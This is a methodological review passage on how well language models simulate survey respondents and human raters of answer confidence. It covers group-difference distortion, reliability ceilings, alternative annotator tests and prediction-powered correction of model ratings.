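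Those are some of the most extreme cases, and the typical exaggeration may be partly an artifact of sample size. Chen and colleagues calculated the human η² from thousands of people but the simulated η² from only about 100 respondents per question. Small samples push η² up because groups always differ a little by chance. With seven political groups and 100 respondents, the expected value is (7 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 6%, even if the groups have identical opinions. In the GSS, the models' median excess over the human value ranged from about 3 to 10 percentage points, so chance could account for a good part of it, though not for a jump from 1.5% to 67%. Calculating the human value from the same 100 people would show how much of the excess is due to chance.

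Pew's digital twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

### How a simulation can do both

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. Suppose two groups rate a policy from 0 to 10, with averages of 5.5 and 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The variance is 0.25 between the groups and 4 within them, so η², the between-group share of the total variance, is 0.25/4.25, or about 6%. If a simulation gives averages of 5.2 and 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, the gap between the averages shrinks from 1 point to 0.4, but η² rises to 0.04/0.08, or 50%. Wang and colleagues' measure would show flattening in the same answers where Chen and colleagues' would show exaggeration.

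This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found gaps that were too large in percentage points. The way the model answers may also contribute. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. A model that always gives each group's most common answer reports 100% and 0%, which turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. If the real figures are 80% and 60%, the same model reports 100% for both groups and the gap disappears. Answering this way exaggerates the gap when the groups have different majorities and removes it when they have the same one.

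Wang and colleagues avoided this rounding by using the models' probabilities for every option, whereas Pew drew one answer per respondent. This difference fits the finding of flattening in one study and exaggeration in the other. But Chen and colleagues found about as much excess η² when they asked the models for probabilities, so the answer format probably isn't the deciding factor either.

The studies also covered different groups and topics. Wang and colleagues found the worst flattening for religion and ethnic origin, while many of Chen and colleagues' most striking examples concern political views. Models may have stronger stereotypes about conservatives than about Catholics. Because the direction of the error varies, a researcher can't correct a simulation by multiplying all its group differences by the same number.

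### Opinions that fit together too well

A simulated survey could have the right average for every question but the wrong correlations between answers. Suppose half of the public supports gun control and half supports higher taxes. The two halves might be the same people, or the two opinions might be unrelated. The averages are the same in both cases, but the correlation is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

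In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared real people with respondents simulated by 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. They calculated the correlations between all the questions, then measured how much of the variation a single dimension could explain. If everyone were consistently left-wing or right-wing, one dimension would explain nearly all of it. The simulated respondents came substantially closer to this than real people did. They also lacked much of the secondary structure in human opinion, which might come, for example, from people who are left-wing about the economy but conservative about religion.

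When Barrie and Cerina accounted for the demographic traits in the personas, the links between attitudes weakened far more for the models than for people. The models' opinions therefore seem to be linked largely because they all follow from the same few traits. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a different US election survey and likewise found weak subgroup results and doubtful reasoning behind the answers. It also found that the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

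### Verasight's tests of digital twins

The polling company Verasight has run several tests of simulated respondents, including some with fairly recent models. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the simulations doing badly. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe four of the tests in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

In the first study, GPT-4o-mini answered three questions as 1,500 of the company's respondents. Its estimate of President Trump's approval was off by only about four points overall, but its errors reached 30 points for small subgroups, and hardly any simulated respondents answered "don't know" to a question about zoning. In the second, the researchers provided more information about each person and used a newer model, which improved the results on some questions and worsened them on others. In the third, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000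 people answering 52 questions about topics such as health care and technology, with an average error of 14.5 points.

The fourth test was an attempt to build the best possible simulation. It used 1,000 demographic profiles from census data, each assigned a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote based on earlier surveys. GPT-5.4 then reasoned about each profile and gave probabilities for the answers to 16 questions. The error averaged 6.6 points but varied greatly by question.

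| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Military operation in Iran | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The two best results are close to the accuracy of a real poll of 1,000 people. They are on the questions pollsters ask most often, so a simulation is least needed there. The strike in Venezuela happened after the model was trained, and no profile could indicate how much attention the public had paid to it.

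The errors were larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the simulation pulled both groups toward an even split. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the language model, but their profiles may have contributed. They used separate statistical models to assign each person's party, ideology and vote. If this made too many simulated Democrats conservatives or Trump voters, Democrats would look too moderate even if GPT-5.4 interpreted every profile perfectly. Comparing how often these combinations occur in the profiles and among the company's real respondents would show whether this happened.

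Verasight has a stake in the outcome, which is a reason for caution, but its results are hard to dismiss. The company invited researchers from across the industry to submit the questions for its third test (Morris and Leff, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*) and published its full prompts for the fourth. Pew reached a similar conclusion about its own twins, though it also relies on surveys of people. Gallup, another polling organization, is testing simulated responses made by Simile, a company whose founders did early research on the method (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*).

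Elections are a more neutral test because no survey company decides the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The synthetic data had a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. With so few races, this difference could be due to chance.

### Why randomness and personas may not help

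When a model's answers vary too little, raising the temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often, makes them vary more but won't necessarily make them match human answers. At temperature T, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose people choose three options 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, and the model's own probabilities are 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%. At T = 2, the model's probabilities become about 84%, 10% and 6%. The third option is still the least likely, although 40% of people choose it. Higher temperatures bring all three probabilities closer to a third but never change their order, so no temperature gives the human distribution.

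Li and colleagues calculated their results from GPT-4's probabilities before temperature was applied, so a low temperature can't explain the lack of variety they found. No single temperature would suit every question either, because people agree almost completely on some and are evenly split on others. Random draws could also make a simulated respondent contradict itself from one question to the next, whereas a person who opposes abortion will probably still oppose it in the next question.

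Adding more personas has a different limitation. Variation in a survey comes from two places:

total variance = variance within profiles + variance between profiles

Here a profile is everything the prompt contains about a person. If political views explain 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, the other 98.5% is among people with the same political views. A model that gives the same answer for everyone with the same political views loses all of that 98.5%. More varied personas can raise the total variance, but only by making answers differ more between profiles than they do in reality. The total could then be right while the differences between groups are far too large.

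When Morris and colleagues increased their sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people, the average error only fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the simulated respondents all moved toward the opinion the news summary suggested.

Adding detail to personas can even make simulated answers less accurate. In Li and colleagues' study, when personas specified sex, race and education, GPT-4 most often answered that abortion should always be a woman's choice, which was also the most common answer among people. When the researchers added religion, GPT-4 most often answered that abortion should be allowed only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The mix of personas still matched the survey's respondents, so the overall answer should not have changed. In Wang and colleagues' study, using invented personas with nine details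 gave worse estimates of public opinion than using personas with four details or no persona at all.

Real information about a person should be more useful than invented details, and Park and colleagues' interviews are the best evidence that it is. But the evidence on twins is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a later version of the funhouse-mirrors study, in which twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins built only from the person's demographics. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also reports that twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent.

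### What carries over to judging confidence

None of these studies asked how confident a text sounds, so any lesson for confidence ratings is an inference. Rating the confidence in "probably" is closer to reading comprehension than to holding an opinion. Two people with the same background can disagree completely about abortion, but they have to understand "probably" in roughly the same way to communicate. A model trained on a lot of ordinary English should therefore match the average reading of a phrase more easily than the average opinion on a policy. It has no similar advantage in reproducing how much readers differ, or which groups differ from each other.

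In Belem and colleagues' test, GPT-4's ratings of probability words were closer to the panel's average than a typical person's were, with an error of under 5 points out of 100, but they had far too little spread. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated families. The order was realistic, but the ratings varied too little and understated the differences between groups of respondents. Simulated answers to opinion surveys can be much less accurate. In Wang and colleagues' study, 22 to 51% of the models' answers would have had to change to match the public's overall distribution, and adding demographic profiles to the prompts barely helped.

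The advantage on averages probably shrinks as a text gets longer. Ghafouri and colleagues' rater correlated only 0.400 with people on ordinary explanations, even though rating them required no opinion about their subject. The advantage also shrinks when the rater has a view on the claim, because prior-knowledge bias makes its rating of the wording depend partly on that view. A persona could make this worse if the statement is politically controversial. A model playing a Republican might rate a claim as sounding more confident if Republicans tend to believe it, and real Republicans might do the same to a greater or lesser degree.

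The confidence studies don't really test whether models reproduce differences between groups of readers. Terranova and colleagues found that ratings differed between languages, but they did not ask a model to imitate speakers of each language. Nobody seems to have assigned personas to a model rater and compared the resulting group differences with those between real readers. The opinion surveys don't indicate whether a model would overstate or understate these differences. Simulated users deciding whether to rely on an answer reacted strongly to the AI's stated specialty. This resembles the way simulated respondents follow a demographic label, but the specialty described the AI rather than the reader.

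Wang and colleagues' swapping test would be an easy first step. A researcher could collect a few confidence ratings from each of several hundred readers and give a model those ratings with either the reader's own profile or someone else's. The model would then predict the reader's other ratings. If the predictions changed with the profile while real readers of different ages and backgrounds gave similar ratings, the personas would be adding stereotypes to a task that mostly depends on knowing the language.

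## Tests of whether a model may replace human raters

Even a perfect model rater would not have a correlation of 1 with a human panel. The panel's average depends partly on who happened to be on the panel, and no model can predict that part. A second panel of similar people would give slightly different averages. The correlation between two such panels is the reliability of the average, and a model's expected correlation with one panel is at most about the square root of that reliability.

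To see where the square root comes from, treat each answer's average rating as a true value, which an unlimited panel of similar people would give, plus noise. A perfect rater returns the true value. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives its correlation with the panel's averages as

ceiling = √(variance of true values / variance of panel averages) = √reliability

Researchers can't observe the true values, but they can estimate their variance by subtracting the noise variance. Suppose five people rate each answer from 0 to 100. The averages have a variance of 400 across answers, and individual ratings of the same answer have a variance of 600. Averaging five ratings reduces the noise variance to 600/5 = 120, which leaves 280 for the true values. The reliability is 280/400 = 0.70, and the ceiling is √0.70, or about 0.84.

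If a model's scores correlate at 0.63 with these averages, their estimated correlation with the true values is 0.63/0.84, or about 0.75. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. A weak correlation can remain weak after this correction. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's estimates of how safe places look had a correlation of 0.262 with people's ratings. The ceiling was 0.737, so the corrected correlation was only 0.355.

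Adding people raises the ceiling. If a single rating has reliability r₁, the average of k ratings has reliability

k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

In the safety study, r₁ was 0.138 and each image had 7.4 ratings on average, which gives a reliability of 0.54. Fifteen ratings per image would raise the reliability to about 0.71 and the ceiling to 0.84.

The ceiling is much higher than what one person achieves. In the invented example, r₁ is 280/880, or 0.32, and a sixth person's ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.47 with the panel's averages. The model's 0.63 is better than that but well below the ceiling. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), where 80 trained raters scored recordings of language learners, a perfect model could reach 0.99 on fluency, while a single rater reached 0.62. Agreement between two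 individuals is an even worse guide to the ceiling, because both sets of ratings are noisy. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that such agreement generally underestimates the ceiling for a model.

Ceilings can also differ between parts of a dataset. Cumlin examined a model that predicts how good speech recordings sound to people. Its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.873 overall, against a ceiling of 0.954, but at only 0.392 on clips with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.701. Noisy ratings therefore explain some of the drop but not all of it. A model that rates confidence could show a similar drop on answers that all sound about equally unsure, because there is little true variation to predict.

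The correction treats all disagreement between human raters as noise. That is reasonable for careless ratings, but less so if only half the panel takes "possible" literally. The correction also doesn't remove any constant offset in the model's scores.

### The alternative annotator test

A ceiling makes a correlation easier to interpret, but a researcher still has to decide whether to use the model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a rule for that decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The researcher leaves out each person on the panel in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with everyone else.

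In this invented example, three people and a model rate how sure four answers sound on a scale from 0 to 100. Cara is the person left out.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| Ben | 70 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Cara | 80 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Model | 70 | 45 | 75 | 50 |
| Average of Ana and Ben | 65 | 40 | 85 | 30 |
| Cara's distance from that average | 15 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
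| Model's distance from that average | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

For numerical ratings, Calderon and colleagues measure agreement by the root mean squared difference from the remaining people's ratings. Whoever is closer to the average of those ratings always has the smaller difference, so the distances in the table show who agrees more on each answer. The model is closer on answers 1 and 3 and Cara is closer on answers 2 and 4, so each is ahead on half the answers.

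The researcher then puts Cara back and leaves out Ana. The model is closer than Ana to the average of Ben and Cara on three answers and ties with her on the other. A tie counts for both, so the model is credited with four answers and Ana with one. When Ben is left out, the model is credited with three and Ben with two.

The researcher then subtracts an allowance for the model's lower cost, written ε, from the person's share. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts. The model wins against a person if its share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.

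Four answers are far too few for a significance test, so suppose the same shares held over 100 answers. With ε = 0.1, the model's share would need to exceed 0.40 against Cara, 0.15 against Ana and 0.40 against Ben. Its shares are 0.50, 1.00 and 0.75. The differences for Ana and Ben are significant, even after a correction for running three tests, but the difference for Cara is not (p = 0.16). The model passes because it wins against two of the three people, and the rule requires wins against at least half.

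Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The results depended heavily on ε. When they varied ε for four of the models, nearly all four failed on every dataset with ε below 0.05 and passed on almost every dataset with ε above 0.3. Researchers should therefore choose ε before they see the results. The suggested values of ε are also most lenient when the human raters are experts. This makes sense because experts cost more, but a study that hires experts because it needs accurate ratings might want a smaller ε.

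A model can also pass without telling answers apart. In one dataset of machine-written summaries, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency. A program that always answered 5 out of 5 would pass because it would tie with people on most items. Mistral-v3, a small model, gave nearly everything a 5. It was at least as close to the other people's scores as the excluded person was 87% of the time, compared with around 45% for the other models. The same could happen with confidence ratings if most answers are flat assertions that people rate near 95. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare ratings more weight. Researchers could also test hedged answers separately.

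### Panels with changing members

The test needs the same people to rate many of the same answers, which is often impractical with crowdworkers. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, each person rated only four explanations. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then compares the agreement among raters before and after replacing one of the three ratings with the model's. The model passes if agreement falls by no more than an allowed amount in at least 95% of the samples.

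The test usually allows agreement to fall by up to 10% of the human disagreement when a model's rating replaces a person's. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04. When people hardly agree at all, this allowance is so large that a model answering at random can pass. In simulations, this began to happen when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

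The tests covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 20 datasets. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95, but this somewhat overstates their performance because a model had up to five chances to pass on the same data. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion with the default prompt, although people agreed with each other reasonably well there (0.31).

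One of the datasets has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Most rating tasks have no such labels, and without them this kind of test can't detect errors that the model shares with the human raters.

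### Replacing one person or everyone

Both tests compare a model with one member of a panel, so passing doesn't show that the model can replace the whole panel. In the earlier example, individual ratings had a variance of 600, so one person's typical error is about 24 points. The average of five people has a typical error of 11 points, and the average of ten has 8. A model with a typical error of 15 points would easily beat most individuals, but it would be less accurate than the average of three people (600/15² = 2.7). Asking the model again would reduce its error only slightly, because its errors tend to repeat.

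Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the best possible rater in their test always gives the panel's average. On every answer, this rater is at least as close to the other raters as each person is. Its ratings contain no information about how much readers disagree.

A model can also pass overall but fail for some groups of raters. Omar and colleagues used a dataset in which people from 13 overlapping demographic groups rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the groups were combined, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model fails if it makes the ratings agree either too much or too little.

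### Comparing the spread of ratings

Researchers can check the spread directly by comparing the whole histogram of human ratings with the model's. Suppose ten people rate one answer, and two models each rate it ten times.

| | Ratings of 30 | Ratings of 60 | Ratings of 90 | Average | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 3 | 60 | |
| Uniform model | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 18 |
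| Varied model | 2 | 4 | 4 | 66 | 6 |

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the least total movement that would turn one histogram into the other, divided by the number of ratings. To make the uniform model's ratings match people's, three have to move from 60 down to 30 and three from 60 up to 90. That is six moves of 30 points, so the distance is 180/10 = 18. For the varied model, one rating has to move from 90 to 30, so the distance is 60/10 = 6.

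The uniform model matches people's average rating exactly but is still three times as far from their ratings as the varied model. Proportional agreement, the chance of matching a randomly chosen person, would reverse the ranking (0.40 for the uniform model and 0.34 for the varied one). It also counts a rating of 65 as a complete miss when people say 60, whereas the Wasserstein distance counts it as a miss of 5 points, which makes the distance well suited to ordered scales. One survey-simulation study in the review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) used a normalized version of the distance to compare models' answers to World Values Survey questions with human answers from five countries.

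Two panels of ten people would differ by chance, so the model's distance from a human panel should be compared with the distance between two human panels of the same size. The distance should be calculated for each answer before averaging. If a model swapped the ratings that people give to hedged and unhedged answers, its histogram over the whole dataset could still match the human one perfectly.

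### Errors that depend on the answer

Errors on different kinds of answers can cancel out in an average, as they can with prior-knowledge bias. Calculating signed errors separately for right and wrong answers reveals that bias, and the same approach works for short and long answers, different languages, and answers by different AIs.

A model rater's scores alone can't show whether it is handling answer length correctly. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer. If length also makes an answer sound surer, a good rater should give longer answers higher scores, and one that ignored length would be wrong. Detecting an error therefore requires checking whether the gap between the model's scores and people's scores differs between short and long answers. Evidence from other judging tasks is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the effect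 of length varied by model family, while *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no effect in 21 judges that compared pairs of answers using a single set of instructions.

Errors that depend on which AI wrote an answer are especially harmful because they can reverse the comparison a study was meant to make. For example, if a rater scores the first AI's answers 0.05 too high and the second AI's 0.05 too low, the first AI will score higher even when the second should lead by up to 0.10.

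| | People's average rating | Model rater's average | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Second AI | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| All answers | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.00 |

A model rater can do very well on standard measures and still be wrong about which of two AIs sounds more confident. In this example, people think the second AI sounds surer, but the model rater's scores favor the first. If the human ratings of each AI's answers have a standard deviation of 0.20, the rater's correlation with people over all the answers is 0.97, its mean absolute error is 0.05, and its overall bias is zero. Scoring more answers would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain, and subtracting a constant from all the scores wouldn't correct it.

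Finding such an error requires human ratings of answers from each AI. Suppose the difference between the model's score and the average score from five people has a standard deviation of 0.15 across answers. An 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.10 between the two signed errors in the table would then require about 35 answers from each AI. A gap of 0.05 would require about 140. A validation set of 100 answers spread over ten AIs could therefore miss errors large enough to matter.

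Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found reversals of this kind in practice. They had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on, then ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts. Rank correlations with the human ranking (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, Luna reversed the human order of 15, Gemini and Haiku reversed 2 each, and the larger Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reversed 6 each. The range of correlations was about as wide for English conversations (0.11 to 0.94) as for other languages (0.17 to 0.89).

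Separate results by provider could show whether these differences were systematic or random, which the rankings alone could not. Compared with human voters, Luna strongly favored Anthropic's chatbots. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored their own companies' chatbots, while Haiku did the opposite. The models were judging which answer was better, so they might not show the same preferences when rating confidence.

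Han and Kim tested whether confirmation by a second model could replace human ratings, using the 23 pairs of chatbots where people had a clear favorite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched people on 22 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so checking one against the other did not catch the error. Luna gave a clear result on 14 pairs but was right on only 7. Accepting Luna's results only when Haiku agreed removed most of the errors but left results for just 8 of the 23 pairs. Without the human votes, a researcher could not have known which of these situations applied.

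### Testing the number a study will report

A rater may also order answers well and still get a reported percentage badly wrong. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 set-ups of model judges with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. When a worker preferred one of two responses to the same task, 25 of the set-ups picked the same one at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Responses were scored from 1 to 9, and a score of at least 7 meant that a response was usable without edits. The workers found 61.1% of all the responses acceptable by this standard, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

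A model whose average score is nearly right can still accept the wrong share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B's scores were only 0.12 points too high on average, but it accepted 78.4% of the responses because its scores were bunched near the cutoff. A study of confidence would have the same problem if it reported, for example, the share of an AI's answers that sound at least 80% sure. Lyu and Thompson found that choosing a judge by how well it ordered responses gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the acceptance rate, compared with 5.8 when they chose it by its acceptance rate on other tasks. Validation should therefore test the same quantity the study reports, whether that is an average, a percentage above a cutoff, or a difference between two AIs.

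### Screening a model without a large human sample

Researchers can rule out some models before paying for many human ratings. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks for simulated opinions. They had models rate from 1 to 6 how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person.

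One test is logical consistency. If the simulated men give a claim an average rating of 2 and the women 4, the average person's rating must be between 2 and 4. A stricter version requires a single mix of men and women to explain the ratings for all the claims on a topic. Suppose that on one claim men say 2, women say 4 and the average person says 2.5, which implies a population that is one quarter women. If the ratings on another claim are 3, 5 and 4.5, they imply three quarters, and no single population could produce both results. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 passed when the average had to fall between the two groups on at least 80% of claims, and 19 passed the stricter version.

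The other check compares the simulated answers with what experts expect. They expect men and women not to differ about an obvious statement such as "A circle is round", but to differ about claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. Some of the failures were tiny, such as GPT-5-mini's gap of 0.11 points between simulated men and women on the obvious statements. A gap that small can be statistically significant because a model's repeated answers vary so little, but it would hardly matter in practice.

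The two checks detect different faults. After the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims, it met the expectations on both topics but passed the stricter consistency check on only one of four topics.

Similar checks would be easy to design for confidence ratings, in addition to the tests on single probability words. For example, adding "I'm not certain" to an answer shouldn't raise its score, and replacing one unknown name with another shouldn't change the score.

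Passing these tests is weak evidence that a model's ratings are accurate. Suppose younger readers would rate an answer's confidence at 0.50, older readers at 0.60, and readers in general at 0.55, while a model gives 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75. The model's ratings are consistent with each other and the difference between the groups is right, but every rating is 0.20 too high. The researchers' expectations about a group may also be wrong, and if they come from a stereotype that the model shares, the model will pass by reproducing it. Neumann and colleagues regard a pass as evidence of basic viability, after which a model may still need testing against human data.

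### Testing again after a change

A validation result applies to the model, prompt and settings that were tested. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts from the same judge matched 86% of the time, while verdicts from different judges matched 76%. Changing the prompt template or the temperature also altered the verdicts.

A prompt change that seems to improve a model rater can make it worse for its actual purpose. Lyu and Thompson first had a fine-tuned judge score responses one at a time, then showed the same judge all the responses to a task together, along with scored examples. The share of response pairs it ordered correctly rose from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation between its average scores and the workers' averages fell from 0.215 to 0.096 across tasks and from 0.254 to 0.087 across occupations. The same pattern appeared with new tasks and new workers. All of these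 correlations are low, partly because there were few human ratings per task or occupation, but that can't explain the decline, since the human ratings were the same before and after the change.

This probably happened because the judge began ranking the responses within each set instead of scoring them on a common scale. The best response to a hard task and the best response to an easy one could then get similar scores. A confidence rater that scores answers in batches could have the same problem.

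*Reliability without Validity* notes that companies update the models they host without changing the version number, so a model can change without the researcher doing anything. Getting the same score on repeated requests doesn't show that the score is right, because a model can be consistently wrong. Two of the model judges in that study gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time on repeated trials but still strongly favored answers in a certain position.

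Retesting is cheap if researchers keep a fixed set of answers with human ratings. At the prices reported for labeling hate speech, having five people rate each of 100 answers is a one-time cost of about $42, and rescoring the answers with a model costs around 10 cents. Researchers can then compare the old and new scores on the same answers, overall and by condition. They should hold out some of the answers while adjusting the prompt, since a prompt tuned on the whole set will look more accurate on that set than on other answers. When the AIs being studied change, the set also needs human-rated answers from the new AIs, which may hedge in ways that none of the old answers do.

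## Correcting model ratings with a small human sample

A researcher who has human ratings of a few hundred answers can use them to correct a model rater's averages as well as to test it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general correction method that works with any model, however biased. It takes the model's average rating over many texts and subtracts the model's average error, which the researcher estimates from a random sample of texts that people have also rated. This correction is usually called rectification.

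Suppose a model rates how sure 10,000 answers sound on a scale from 0 to 100, and its average rating is 72. On 200 other answers, drawn at random from the same source, the model's ratings average 74 and people's ratings average 66. The model's average is 8 points too high on those answers, so the corrected average for the 10,000 is 72 − 8 = 64.

The corrected average is lower than the human average of 66 because the 200 answers people rated probably sound slightly more confident than the rest. The model gave those 200 an average of 74, compared with 72 for the others. The human ratings alone can't show this difference because they cover only the 200 answers.

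### How many human ratings the model is worth

The corrected average has two sources of chance error. The 200 answers may not show the model's average error exactly, and the 10,000 answers may not be perfectly typical either. The standard error combines the two:

standard error = √(s_d²/n + s_m²/N)

Here n is the number of answers that people rated, N is the number that only the model rated, s_d is the standard deviation of the difference between model and human ratings, and s_m is the standard deviation of the model's ratings. If n is 200, N is 10,000, s_d is 12 and s_m is 20, the standard error is √(144/200 + 400/10,000), or 0.87. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 22, their average has a standard error of 22/√200, or 1.56.

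People alone would need to rate about 640 answers (22² divided by 0.87²) to get the standard error down to 0.87. This is the effective number of human ratings, since adding the model's ratings makes 200 human ratings as precise as 640. Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar reduction when classifying galaxies. They needed 449 human-labeled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, but only 189 when they also used a model's labels.

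The correction is more precise when the model's error varies less from answer to answer, which depends on how well the model's ratings follow people's. The average size of the error doesn't appear in the formula. A model that rated every answer exactly 30 points too high could be corrected perfectly, because any sample would reveal the same error. In the example, the standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.84. If the correlation were 0.63, s_d would be about 18, and the corrected estimate from 200 human ratings would be only as precise as an estimate from about 290 human ratings alone.

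For a plain average, spreading the human ratings over many answers works better than collecting several for each. Suppose different people's ratings of the same answer have a variance of 600, and the model's errors, measured against the average reader, have a variance of 100. With 1,000 human ratings, collecting five for each of 200 answers gives a standard error of √((600/5 + 100)/200), or 1.05, ignoring the small contribution from the 10,000 answers. Collecting one for each of 1,000 answers gives √(700/1,000), or 0.84.

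These formulas treat the ratings as independent. If ten people do all the rating and several of them tend to give high ratings, the corrected average will be too high however many answers they rate, and the standard error won't reflect this bias. So it is better to have many people rate a few answers each.

### Why the sample must be random

The correction assumes that the model's average error is the same, apart from chance, on the answers people rated as on the rest. Choosing those answers at random makes this true even when the cause of the errors is unknown.

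Suppose the model rates unhedged answers 12 points too high and hedged ones correctly, and half of all the answers contain hedges. Its average error is then 6 points. A researcher interested in hedging might ask people to rate a sample that is 90% hedged answers. The estimated error would be 1.2 points, leaving the corrected average 4.8 points too high. The standard error would not reflect this bias, and would be smaller than it should be, because the model's errors vary less when nearly all the answers in the sample are hedged.

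Discarding answers that raters disagreed about, as Tao and colleagues did, can cause the same problem, because the model's average error on the remaining answers may be quite different from its error on the discarded ones.

### A weight for poor raters

With a poor model, the correction can be worse than ignoring the model altogether. If the correlation in the example were zero, subtracting the model's ratings would only add noise, and the 200 human ratings would do the work of about 110. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the model's ratings count:

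corrected average = people's average + λ × (model's average on the unrated answers − model's average on the rated answers)

With λ = 1, this is the original correction, 66 + (72 − 74) = 64. With λ = 0, it is the human average, 66. The weight that gives the smallest standard error is

λ = ρ × (s_h/s_m) / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between model and human ratings and s_h is the standard deviation of the human ratings. With this weight, the effective number of human ratings is

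n / (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

The table applies both versions of the correction to 200 human ratings, with the same standard deviations and 10,000 model ratings as before.

| Correlation | Effective number, no weight | Best weight | Effective number, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 640 | 0.91 | 650 |
| 0.63 | 290 | 0.68 | 330 |
| 0.40 | 180 | 0.43 | 240 |
| 0 | 110 | 0 | 200 |

In this example, the unweighted correction does worse than human ratings alone when the correlation is below about 0.46, while the weighted correction never does, at least in large samples. As N grows, the effective number of human ratings approaches n/(1 − ρ²). With 200 human ratings and a correlation of 0.63, that limit is about 330, however many more answers the model rates.

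*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) estimated how hedging in 5,480 online requests relates to whether people find the requests polite. The study used GPT-4o to label all the requests and 500 human labels for the correction. The unweighted correction reduced the effective number of human labels by 17%, to about 415.

Their own method raised it by 30%, to about 650. Besides using a weight, the method asks the model how confident it is in each label and sends people more of the requests that the model has probably labeled wrongly. This comparison changes both the weighting and the choice of requests, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. With GPT-4o's labels alone, intervals that should have contained the right value 90% of the time did so only 52% of the time.

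### Correcting simulated surveys

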